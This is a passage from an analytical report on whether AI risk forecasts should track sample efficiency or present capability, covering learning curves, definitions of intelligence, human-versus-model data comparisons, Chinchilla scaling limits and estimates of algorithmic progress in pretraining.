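# Sample efficiency or present capability: which should AI risk forecasts track?

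## Two things a forecast can measure

Forecasts of AI risk estimate when AI systems will be able to cause serious harm, and by what route. Forecasters cannot observe the harm in advance, so they track something they can observe from year to year and extend the trend. They could track capability, which is what a model can do on a task today when skilled people have prompted it well and given it suitable tools. They could also track sample efficiency, which is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. This report asks which is the better warning sign.

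Present capability is the more obvious thing to track. A model that can already break into a hospital's computers is dangerous no matter how much data it was trained on, and evaluators can test for that skill directly. Forecasters who track capability often extrapolate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

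The argument for tracking sample efficiency is that long projects, including harmful ones, run into situations nobody prepared for. The target may replace its software, or an experiment may fail for a reason no textbook records. A system that needs a hundred thousand examples of every new thing gets stuck at that point, however high its test scores. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. It also gives a good reason to doubt that sample efficiency matters much. A company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even a hugely wasteful learner can still be worth building.

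Sample efficiency also affects who can build a dangerous system. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* observes that more actors can reach any given level of capability when AI systems need less data to learn. The net effect on misuse, however, depends on how much defences improve at the same time.

### The learning curve

A learning curve plots skill against amount of experience, and it shows both quantities at once. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, trace the idea to the psychologist Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted the repetitions a person needed to memorise longer and longer strings of nonsense syllables. Machine learning researchers usually care about something harder than recitation, namely performance on cases that the learner has not seen. For a learning method $A$ and a training set $S_n$ of $n$ examples, Viering and Loog define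 the curve as

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n}\left[R(A(S_n))\right]$$

where $R$ is the average error on new cases. In words: train on $n$ examples, measure the error on fresh ones, repeat with many other sets of $n$ examples, and take the mean. The averaging guards against one lucky set. Doing this for every $n$ gives a falling curve of errors, and turning it upside down gives a rising curve of skill.

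The curve's height at the left edge reflects prior knowledge, whether designers built it in or the learner acquired it earlier. The slope reflects sample efficiency, or how much skill each additional unit of experience adds. Researchers often use a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right doubles the number of examples. A curve of diminishing returns can then look like a straight line.

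Two hypothetical models are scored out of 100 on a potentially harmful skill. Model A scores 60 after one example and gains 2 points each time the number of examples doubles. Model B scores 20 after one example but gains 6 points per doubling.

| Examples | Doublings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 16 | 4 | 68 | 44 |
| 256 | 8 | 76 | 68 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 84 | 92 |

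An evaluator who tests both models on the first day will worry about A. That judgement will remain correct if the world can supply only a few dozen examples of the skill. But B catches up with A at 80 points, after ten doublings, or about 1,000 examples. If the model can practise thousands of times, say against copies of the software it is meant to attack, B becomes the greater danger, which the first day's test would not have shown. Which model is more dangerous therefore also depends on the amount of experience available, which is determined more by the skill and the world than by either model.

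Crossings like this do occur. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets. The curves crossed in 15 of them, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead when examples were few and decision trees ahead when there were many.

The usual ways of reducing a learning curve to one number all lose information. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list several: the initial score, the final score, the area under the curve, and the time a learner takes to reach a set threshold. The time to threshold comes closest to sample efficiency, but Taylor and Stone warn that the comparison depends on the threshold chosen. For example, model A needs 32 examples to reach 70 points and model B needs about 320, but to reach 90 points, A needs about 33,000 and B about 3,300. A reaches 70 with fewer examples, even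 though it learns more slowly, because it starts with a higher score. A count of examples therefore combines prior knowledge with speed of learning, and only the slope of the curve separates them.

The straight lines are also a simplification. Model B would reach the maximum score of 100 points after roughly 10,000 examples, and Model A after a million. Viering and Loog point out that a logarithmic line must eventually fail for any score with a ceiling, so a forecaster who extends one needs some idea of where scores will stop following it.

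### Two definitions of intelligence

Behind the two variables stand two older attempts to say what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from definitions by psychologists and condense them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts and receives signals in return, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a puzzle, provided that it also pays out a reward. The formula is

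$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The formula adds up the agent's expected reward across all these environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A chess computer scores close to zero because chess is only one of infinitely many environments.

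Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, so the formula can serve as a definition but not as a test. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter expected this effect to be minor for capable agents and simple languages, but *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, cites a finding that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent appear optimal.

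Legg and Hutter's measure is a natural precursor to the capability view, but it also favors fast learners because it counts reward from the first interaction onwards. Legg and Hutter describe such agents as "data efficient". They imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and another that earns 0.2 per round while exploring for 80 rounds, then 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they are 900 and 936, so the ranking reverses, as it did with A and B. They conclude that which agent is better depends on how one values early reward against late reward. A pure snapshot of capability is closer to what they call a static test, which checks knowledge and one-off problem solving, than to a dynamic test, which gives feedback after each problem and measures whether the next attempt improves.

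Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, puts learning at the centre. Intelligence, on this account, is the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, once one controls for what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. Each task contributes, schematically,

$$\text{expected value of}\quad \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

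and the total is an average over tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Priors measure how near to a solution the system began. Experience counts only information that is both relevant to the task and new to the system, so repetition that teaches nothing adds nothing. Generalization difficulty, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far a good solution must depart from the simplest behaviour that would have sufficed in training. If the test merely repeats the training, the difficulty is zero, and so is the credit.

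Chollet includes the denominator because developers can "buy" skill with more data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with the right move, and answer any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough data it would play superbly, but it could handle almost nothing else. Legg and Hutter consider a similar machine, a giant table of precomputed answers, and reach the opposite conclusion. They don't care how it works if it really succeeds across a wide range of environments. Much of the later argument about AI forecasts repeats this disagreement. People who think large models are something like this table expect them to fail when circumstances change, while their opponents reply that a table covering enough situations would cause harm anyway.

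People who meet one definition usually meet the other. A strong human chess player must have learned the game, so we can fairly infer an ability to learn other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. But he also grants that measuring performance on a task is entirely appropriate when that task, as specified, is all one cares about. A forecaster who fears one well-defined act can therefore test for that act. This approach becomes a problem for harms that require a system to handle situations its makers did not foresee.

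*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance definitions risk being so loose that existing systems already pass, and that skill-acquisition definitions risk being so tight that they measure aptitude for one family of abstract puzzles. Chollet also insists on comparing systems with humans, because he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only ones we can meaningfully assess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) keeps the emphasis on fast adaptation but drops the comparison with humans, because systems can surpass human performance without imitating it. Dropping it seems safer for risk forecasts, since a harmful skill need not be one that people learn easily.

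### Other kinds of efficiency, and competence in use

People discussing AI progress often say "efficiency" without specifying which kind. Compute efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. In 2020, OpenAI used this sense when it defined algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the computation needed to train a specific capability, and it listed sample efficiency as a separate measure that matters when data is scarce. One can improve without the other. A programmer who finds a faster way to do the same arithmetic on the same examples improves compute efficiency but not sample efficiency. Training on a small dataset many times may produce more skill per example while using more computation. Chollet also distinguishes efficiency in information from efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the latest in a line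 of benchmarks that grew out of his definition, combines several of these into action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs in an unfamiliar environment.

Capability differs from deployed competence, which is what AI systems achieve in real use with the tools and limits they have there. Part of the difference comes from the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act, and part comes from the tests. Benchmark problems are neatly packaged, and Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) points out that the answers are simplified too. A grader marks code right or wrong, but in a working company correct code may still duplicate something that exists elsewhere or make next month's changes harder. Second Thoughts compares a model at work to an employee on the first day, who does not yet know where anything is. An employee does better in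 the second month, and whether a model does depends on how much it can learn on the job. The gap between capability and deployed competence may therefore depend partly on sample efficiency.

### Where AI systems learn

An AI model can learn in four places, each with its own learning curve. In all but the third, learning changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

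Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Developers measure that text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word.

In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and a program or a person scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The context window is the text a model can use at one time, including its instructions and its own earlier work. In-context learning is improvement from examples, notes and feedback in that window while the model's weights stay the same.

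Developers usually freeze a model's weights on release, but they can also let them change afterward. Test-time training changes the weights for the task at hand. In continual learning, a model keeps what it learns in use over weeks or months without losing older skills.

These curves are linked because the skill a model gains in one stage sets its starting point in the next. A measure of sample efficiency can therefore include the earlier learning or leave it out, a choice Taylor and Stone describe for learners that carry knowledge from one task to another. Suppose a model picks up an unfamiliar board game from five worked examples in its context window. It looks efficient if we count only those examples, but very inefficient if we add everything it read in pretraining. Both counts are legitimate, and the right one depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how soon an existing model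 could acquire a dangerous skill can leave out pretraining, since it has already been done, but someone who wants to know whether a new group could build such a model from nothing has to include it.

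## How much more data AI needs than people do

The best-known comparison is by word count. Dwarkesh assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At sixteen waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words by age eighteen, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

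That figure is at the top of his range, and it depends on how much talk and reading the person grew up with. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives bounds. Children hear between about 100,000 words a month, if there is little talk around them, and roughly a million. A keen reader adds some 10 million words a year. By age 20, the total is between 30 million and 400 million words. The table counts each token as three quarters of a word.

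| Language met by about age 20 | In tokens | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million words (Frank, low) | 40 million | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 200 million words (Dwarkesh) | 270 million | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| 400 million words (Frank, high) | 530 million | 19,000 | 190,000 |

The gap in language data is therefore between four and six orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000 to 1,000,000. Frank's 2023 estimate was lower, at three to five orders of magnitude, because he compared people with GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which learned from roughly half a trillion and one trillion tokens. Training sets have grown since then, which has widened the gap. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much text developers can afford to use, which may be more than a model needs for any one skill. A frontier model also learns more law, medicine and programming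 than any one person knows, whereas a strict measure of sample efficiency would compare how much data each needs to reach the same level of skill.

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Dwarkesh argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more experience, even if we add 16 years of physical intuition to the teenager's total. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software on. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that is about 7 million and 330 million hours, or about 330,000 and 17 million times the teenager's 20 hours of practice. Counting the roughly 93,000 waking hours in 16 years lowers those ratios to about 70 and 3,600. Dwarkesh's estimate fits Tesla's fleet and looks too high for Waymo's, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated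 miles. Mileage probably overstates what the learning required, because many of the real miles come from cars that could already drive.

### Evolution as pretraining

Changing when the count starts cut the driving ratio by a factor of more than 1,000. Some people would start it even earlier, arguing that evolution pretrained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years.

Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. The genome is actually smaller than he says, which strengthens his argument. Each of its 3 billion letters is one of four, which takes two bits, so the whole genome fits in about 0.75 gigabytes. Evolution can't have passed down a finished set of connection strengths. He thinks it found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions (the quantities a learner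 tries to reduce).

A genome is too small to hold inherited weights, but it has room for many short rules, and a short rule can greatly reduce the experience a learner needs. For example, programmers who build networks for recognising images often write in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture. This takes a few lines of code, and the network then doesn't have to learn about cats in the top left corner and cats in the bottom right separately. We therefore can't work out from the genome's size how much data a good starting structure saves.

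His other reply seems stronger to me than an argument from a storage limit alone would be. He grants that evolution explains pretraining, but asks why each further skill still takes so much data.

An educated adult can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples that teach a model a single skill. Both the adult and the model start with a broad education, but this comparison leaves out what a model can learn without further training, such as an unfamiliar notation from one example in its context window.

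### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model is trained on. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours, which gives about 1.15 million gigabytes. The model's 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, come to 20,000 gigabytes. The same calculation for a 12-year-old gives a ratio of about 170.

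Some of these inputs need correcting. Recordings from guinea pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Two eyes see mostly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps a fifth to what the first delivers. Training sets have also grown, to about 40 trillion tokens for some openly documented models. With these corrections, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 300,000 gigabytes, about 4 times the 80,000 gigabytes of training text. The ratio rises to about 15 if we count only the part of the text that a good predictor could not have guessed, roughly 4 bits a token. That higher ratio overstates how much more data the child receives, because much of what the eyes deliver is predictable too.

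On this count the child has seen more data than the model. Dwarkesh also includes the senses, but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A hundred billion tokens over eighteen years is about 260 for each waking second. The corrected retinal figure of 12 million bits a second would be 3 million tokens at 4 bits each, about ten thousand times as many. Chollet's definition of experience, which includes only information that is relevant and new, supports the lower count, because an hour looking at the same classroom wall teaches a child very little.

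People born blind are the best evidence against counting sensory data by volume. Vision probably supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, yet people who have never seen are as intelligent as everyone else. Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who sign and read must take in far fewer than 200 million words, though he cites no measurement. These cases show that people don't need the full stream of sensory data, or either sight or hearing in particular. But a blind child still handles objects, moves about and talks to people, and a deaf child watches people. A modest amount of experience tied to real things may therefore still be worth far more than the same amount of text, which is one explanation Frank considers. He also suggests that children gain from taking part in conversations, whereas a model is trained only on what other people wrote.

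### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much earlier experience helps people play video games. They built a simple platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then redrew it in several ways to hide familiar cues without changing the underlying game. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

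| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 minutes |
| What each object is | 4.3 minutes |
| Which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 minutes |
| Meanings swapped, with ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| That things which look alike behave alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Which parts of the picture are objects at all | 7.7 minutes |
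| All the visual cues about objects together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, up from about 3, and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

People finished a smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, and in about 6,500 after it was redrawn to hide what things were. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million for either version, so people were about 1,300 times as efficient with familiar pictures and 600 times as efficient without them. Hiding everything in the larger game reduced people's efficiency by a factor of 11. If the same factor held in the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 key presses and would still be more than a hundred times as efficient as the program. This is a rough guess, because the larger game was too hard for any learning program the researchers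 had, but it suggests that visual familiarity explains about one of the three orders of magnitude in the human lead.

Other kinds of experience may explain more. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers themselves could barely finish the game, even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version. The program also used a learning method from 2017, and later programs that practise inside a learned model of the game need far less play.

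Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, people assumed a princess was the goal and walked straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### How much a bigger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain is very large. Dwarkesh assumes it has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, or adjustable weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, developers might reach human sample efficiency by building models 20 times as large.

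A formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, puts a limit on this hope. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted what people now call the Chinchilla law, after a model they built with its help:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

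$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

Training takes computation roughly proportional to $N \times D$. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must therefore use about 1% less text. The larger size cuts the second term by $\alpha$ percent of itself, and the lost text raises the third by $\beta$ percent of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel:

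$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is then $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term, and together they come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. Now let the model grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. A smaller dataset $D'$ gives the same loss as before when

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

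With the published values, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data. Dwarkesh's estimate of "a factor of ~10" is close enough, and he says other constants would not change the nature of the result.

Several later fits can be used to check that. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to a different body of text, with the two exponents set equal. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that model size and data interact, and raise the sum of the two terms to a further power. That power drops out of the derivation above, so the same formula gives the limit.

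| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Most data that size can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, 302 existing runs, original law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, same runs, new law | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
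| Videau and colleagues, their own runs, new law | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 3 to 14, depending on the constants used, while the gap between AI and people is a factor of tens of thousands. A finite model would save less. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a model 20 times as large, about the size of a brain by synapse count, would need roughly a quarter of the data.

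The derivation assumes a model that starts at the best ratio of data to parameters, about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on much more text because small models are cheaper to run. For a model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same constants imply that the data could be cut by a factor of about 160. Such models seem inefficient partly because their developers chose to use more data in training to save money later.

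### Why the law may not describe brains

A person with 100 trillion synapses who encounters 270 million tokens has fewer than three tokens per million synapses. No one has fitted the law at a ratio anywhere near that low. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it described their data badly only for the five models with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4, and they left those out of their main fit. Some of these models had far higher losses than others trained with similar computation. Videau and colleagues likewise find that the original law errs most, by several percent, where size and data are badly out of balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the difference in computation between the fitted and predicted models grows. The recommended split of a computing budget between model size and data has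 held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and confirmed that recommendation. This supports the starting point of the derivation but not its extension to infinite size.

The constants also depend on the training method. The models used to estimate them learned from plentiful text, and their developers wanted to save computation. A method designed for scarce text could have different exponents, which would change the limit. So developers can use the formula to estimate what size alone would achieve with the present method, but not to rule out a better method.

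The comparison is also difficult because people are worse at predicting the next token than even early language models were. An adult who speaks fluently after 200 million words has learned something that the loss measures poorly, rather than reaching a frontier model's loss on a small dataset. Dwarkesh concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". That is probably right, but the difference could come from the learning algorithm, the starting structure, or the learning objective.

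### Children learn words faster as they go

One possible explanation for the difference is that children get better at learning. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. At least three times per child, parents had marked which words on a standard list the child said.

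Frank pictures each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and when the bucket is full the child can say it. An exponent $\kappa$ describes whether the drops get bigger with age. The odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to the power $\kappa$, and if $\kappa$ is 1, the drops stay the same size. The estimates for the five datasets ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so when a child gets 10% older, the odds roughly triple, where constant drops would raise them by only 10%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The version with constant drops also fits badly, because it implies that children learn some of the listed words at five months and others at 21 years.

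Frank trained copies of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on up to 24 million words of recorded conversation with children, about as many words as a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well the models predicted each word during training. Because this training repeated the same text, he also trained 180 separate models on 18 amounts of text, starting at half a million words. Learning did not accelerate in either case, and the exponent for a typical word was close to 1. Each doubling of the text, early or late, removed about a fifth of the loss that more text could still remove. When he applied the models' curve-fitting method to the children's records, he still got exponents of about 6 to 10, so the difference between children and models does not come from the statistical method.

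The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. Children's memory and processing speed improve with age, and they also use words they know to work out new ones. If brain development explains the acceleration, AI developers can learn little from it, but if children learn faster by using what they already know, developers could try to build a learner that does the same. The study cannot separate these explanations because it fits curves to records and does not intervene. Parents' reports also mix knowing a word with being able to pronounce it. The amount of speech around children is a less likely explanation, since recordings show it staying roughly constant over these ages.

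Models of this size can't settle the question for frontier systems. Frank notes that in-context learning usually appears only with vastly more data than children receive. A model with 124 million parameters, trained on 24 million words, is unlikely to show it, so the result applies to ordinary pretraining on a child's scale of data. A frontier model might well learn its ten-thousandth technical term from fewer examples than its hundredth, and this experiment would not have detected that.

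### How much of the gap is left

Dwarkesh thinks that people are still thousands to millions of times as sample-efficient as current models. He thinks size explains about a factor of ten of this gap, and that evolution and the senses explain very little of it.

Defenders of current methods think that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as comparing an experienced human with an untrained network, or a child who can see and touch things with a model that only reads. In the driving example, the network also has to fit inside a car. Tesla's widely installed computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, room for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. Defenders expect known techniques, such as replaying old experience and generating synthetic data, to close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation.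 They also say developers have had little reason to use less text while it was cheap. In 2023, Frank also attributed part of the difference to unequal tests, but expected a gap to persist because adults pass most of the tests given to language models despite having encountered far less language.

For language, AI needs 19,000 to 2.5 million times as much data as a person, or 1,900 to 250,000 times as much after dividing by ten to adjust for size. Whether the remaining gap is real depends mostly on how much a child's experience apart from words helps with learning language. Nobody has measured this, and the evidence from blind people makes it hard to defend an answer based on the amount of visual data alone.

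Driving would make a fairer test. Researchers could give one general learning program the equivalent of a childhood of video, text and play in simulated worlds, then 20 hours at the wheel. As of mid-2026, no one had shown a program that could learn to drive this way. People who believe in a large gap think this suggests an important algorithm is missing, though they disagree about what that means for when dangerous AI will arrive. Their opponents agree that some pieces are missing, mainly for learning a reusable model of the world, but they also blame cost, and they expect that a program able to learn this way would be far too big for a car's computer.

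## Is pretraining getting more out of each word?

The best-known figure for progress in pretraining measures computation rather than text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared 231 language models by date, training computation and how well they predicted text. The computation needed for a given quality of prediction halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. People often take this as the speed at which learning methods improve.

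Developers can train a model with less computation even if it doesn't learn more from each word. One way is to shrink the model and leave the learning method alone. Many did so after 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the usual models were too large for the amount of text they learned from. Shrinking an oversized model raises compute efficiency but lowers sample efficiency. For example, suppose a model is 10 times larger than the best size for the loss it reaches. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, a developer who switches to the best size gets the same loss with 2.9 times less computation, but needs 3.5 times as much text.

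Better text can also save computation, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* now counts improvements in data quality along with improvements in algorithms. A model trained on well-chosen text learns more per token, much as a student learns more per page from a good textbook, but it is no better at learning from a given text. Forecasters can ignore this distinction when estimating the cost of the next model, but it matters if they are worried about a system that copes with unfamiliar situations, where nobody has filtered the experience in advance.

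A single number can obscure these effects. Magic, an AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less computation. That figure doesn't show whether Magic's model was trained on less text or more.

### Where the gain came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would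 give 21.7. The researchers were trying to explain an estimated 22,000-fold reduction from 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing factor seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If these curves continue up to the computation developers used in 2023, the total gain since the LSTM is a factor of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the corrected split between model size and text for 3.7, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 for everything else the researchers counted.

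Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, illustrates the consequence with an imaginary case. Suppose the field adopts the Transformer in 2018, then does nothing until 2025 but build bigger models. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM might grow tenfold only because the models are bigger, and Epoch AI's method would count that as a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the corrected split, better learning methods have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.

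Commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed. One pointed out that Epoch AI's data include models trained in different years with similar computation, so the method should in principle be able to separate the effects of time and scale, although the two rose together so closely that the result is very noisy. Another listed 15 techniques in recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, roughly halves the computation needed by itself. The same commenter said that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on a commonsense test with about a tenth of the computation and no obvious trick in its design. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much book text. Either explanation could be right, since the models differed in many ways.

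Anson Ho, who led the 2024 analysis, accepts much of the criticism in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. The analysis assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption growth might be as much as 9 times slower. Ho also doubts the alternative account, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate includes better data and the training that follows pretraining, and its interval is so wide that it is of little use for setting dates.

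Experiments from September 2026 separate the effects of data and model design more directly. The researchers chose one representative public model recipe and one representative public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on the combinations, such as GPT-2's recipe with the heavily filtered web text of 2025. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length, and the researchers looked for the best model size at each compute budget. With $10^{19}$ operations, newer data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0 (1.51 per year), and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 per year). The savings overlap, as they did for Gundlach and colleagues, so changing both reduced the computation by a factor of about 15 (1.57 per year), rather than the 44 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

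The test score averages ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and is noisy enough that one later recipe scored worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget. That budget is ten thousand times smaller than the $10^{23}$ operations to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, since a large model has the capacity to absorb mediocre text as well. Many inventions since 2019 exist to keep huge training runs stable, and their value can't show up in a small run. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 may therefore be quite different at the frontier.

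The recipe factor does allow a rough conversion from computation to text. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same, model size grows in proportion to the text $D$, and computation $C$ grows with its square:

$$C \propto N \times D \propto D^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D_{\text{old}}}{D_{\text{new}}} = \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}}$$

A 3.7-fold saving in computation then corresponds to a 1.9-fold saving in text over six years, or about 11% a year. The same conversion would turn the 8-month halving into a 1.7-fold saving in text each year, but the assumption fails there because part of that gain came from changing the ratio.

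### The same text with unlimited computation

Researchers can avoid the conversion by giving every method the same text and as much computation as it can use. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 million tokens of web text, a little less language than Dwarkesh estimates a person encounters by age eighteen. They expect developers to be limited by text rather than computation soon, because the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%.

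They measure the data saving as $D'/D$, where $D$ is the number of tokens the new method needs to reach some loss and $D'$ is the number the standard method would need to reach the same loss.

With the standard method, a model with 300 million parameters did best with 8 passes over the text and got worse with many more, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Both problems come from overfitting. Each batch of text changes the weights only slightly, so one pass leaves a lot unlearned and the next few passes help. After that, the model increasingly learns accidental details of the particular sentences, such as a misspelt name, which make its predictions about new text worse. A larger model can learn more of these details.

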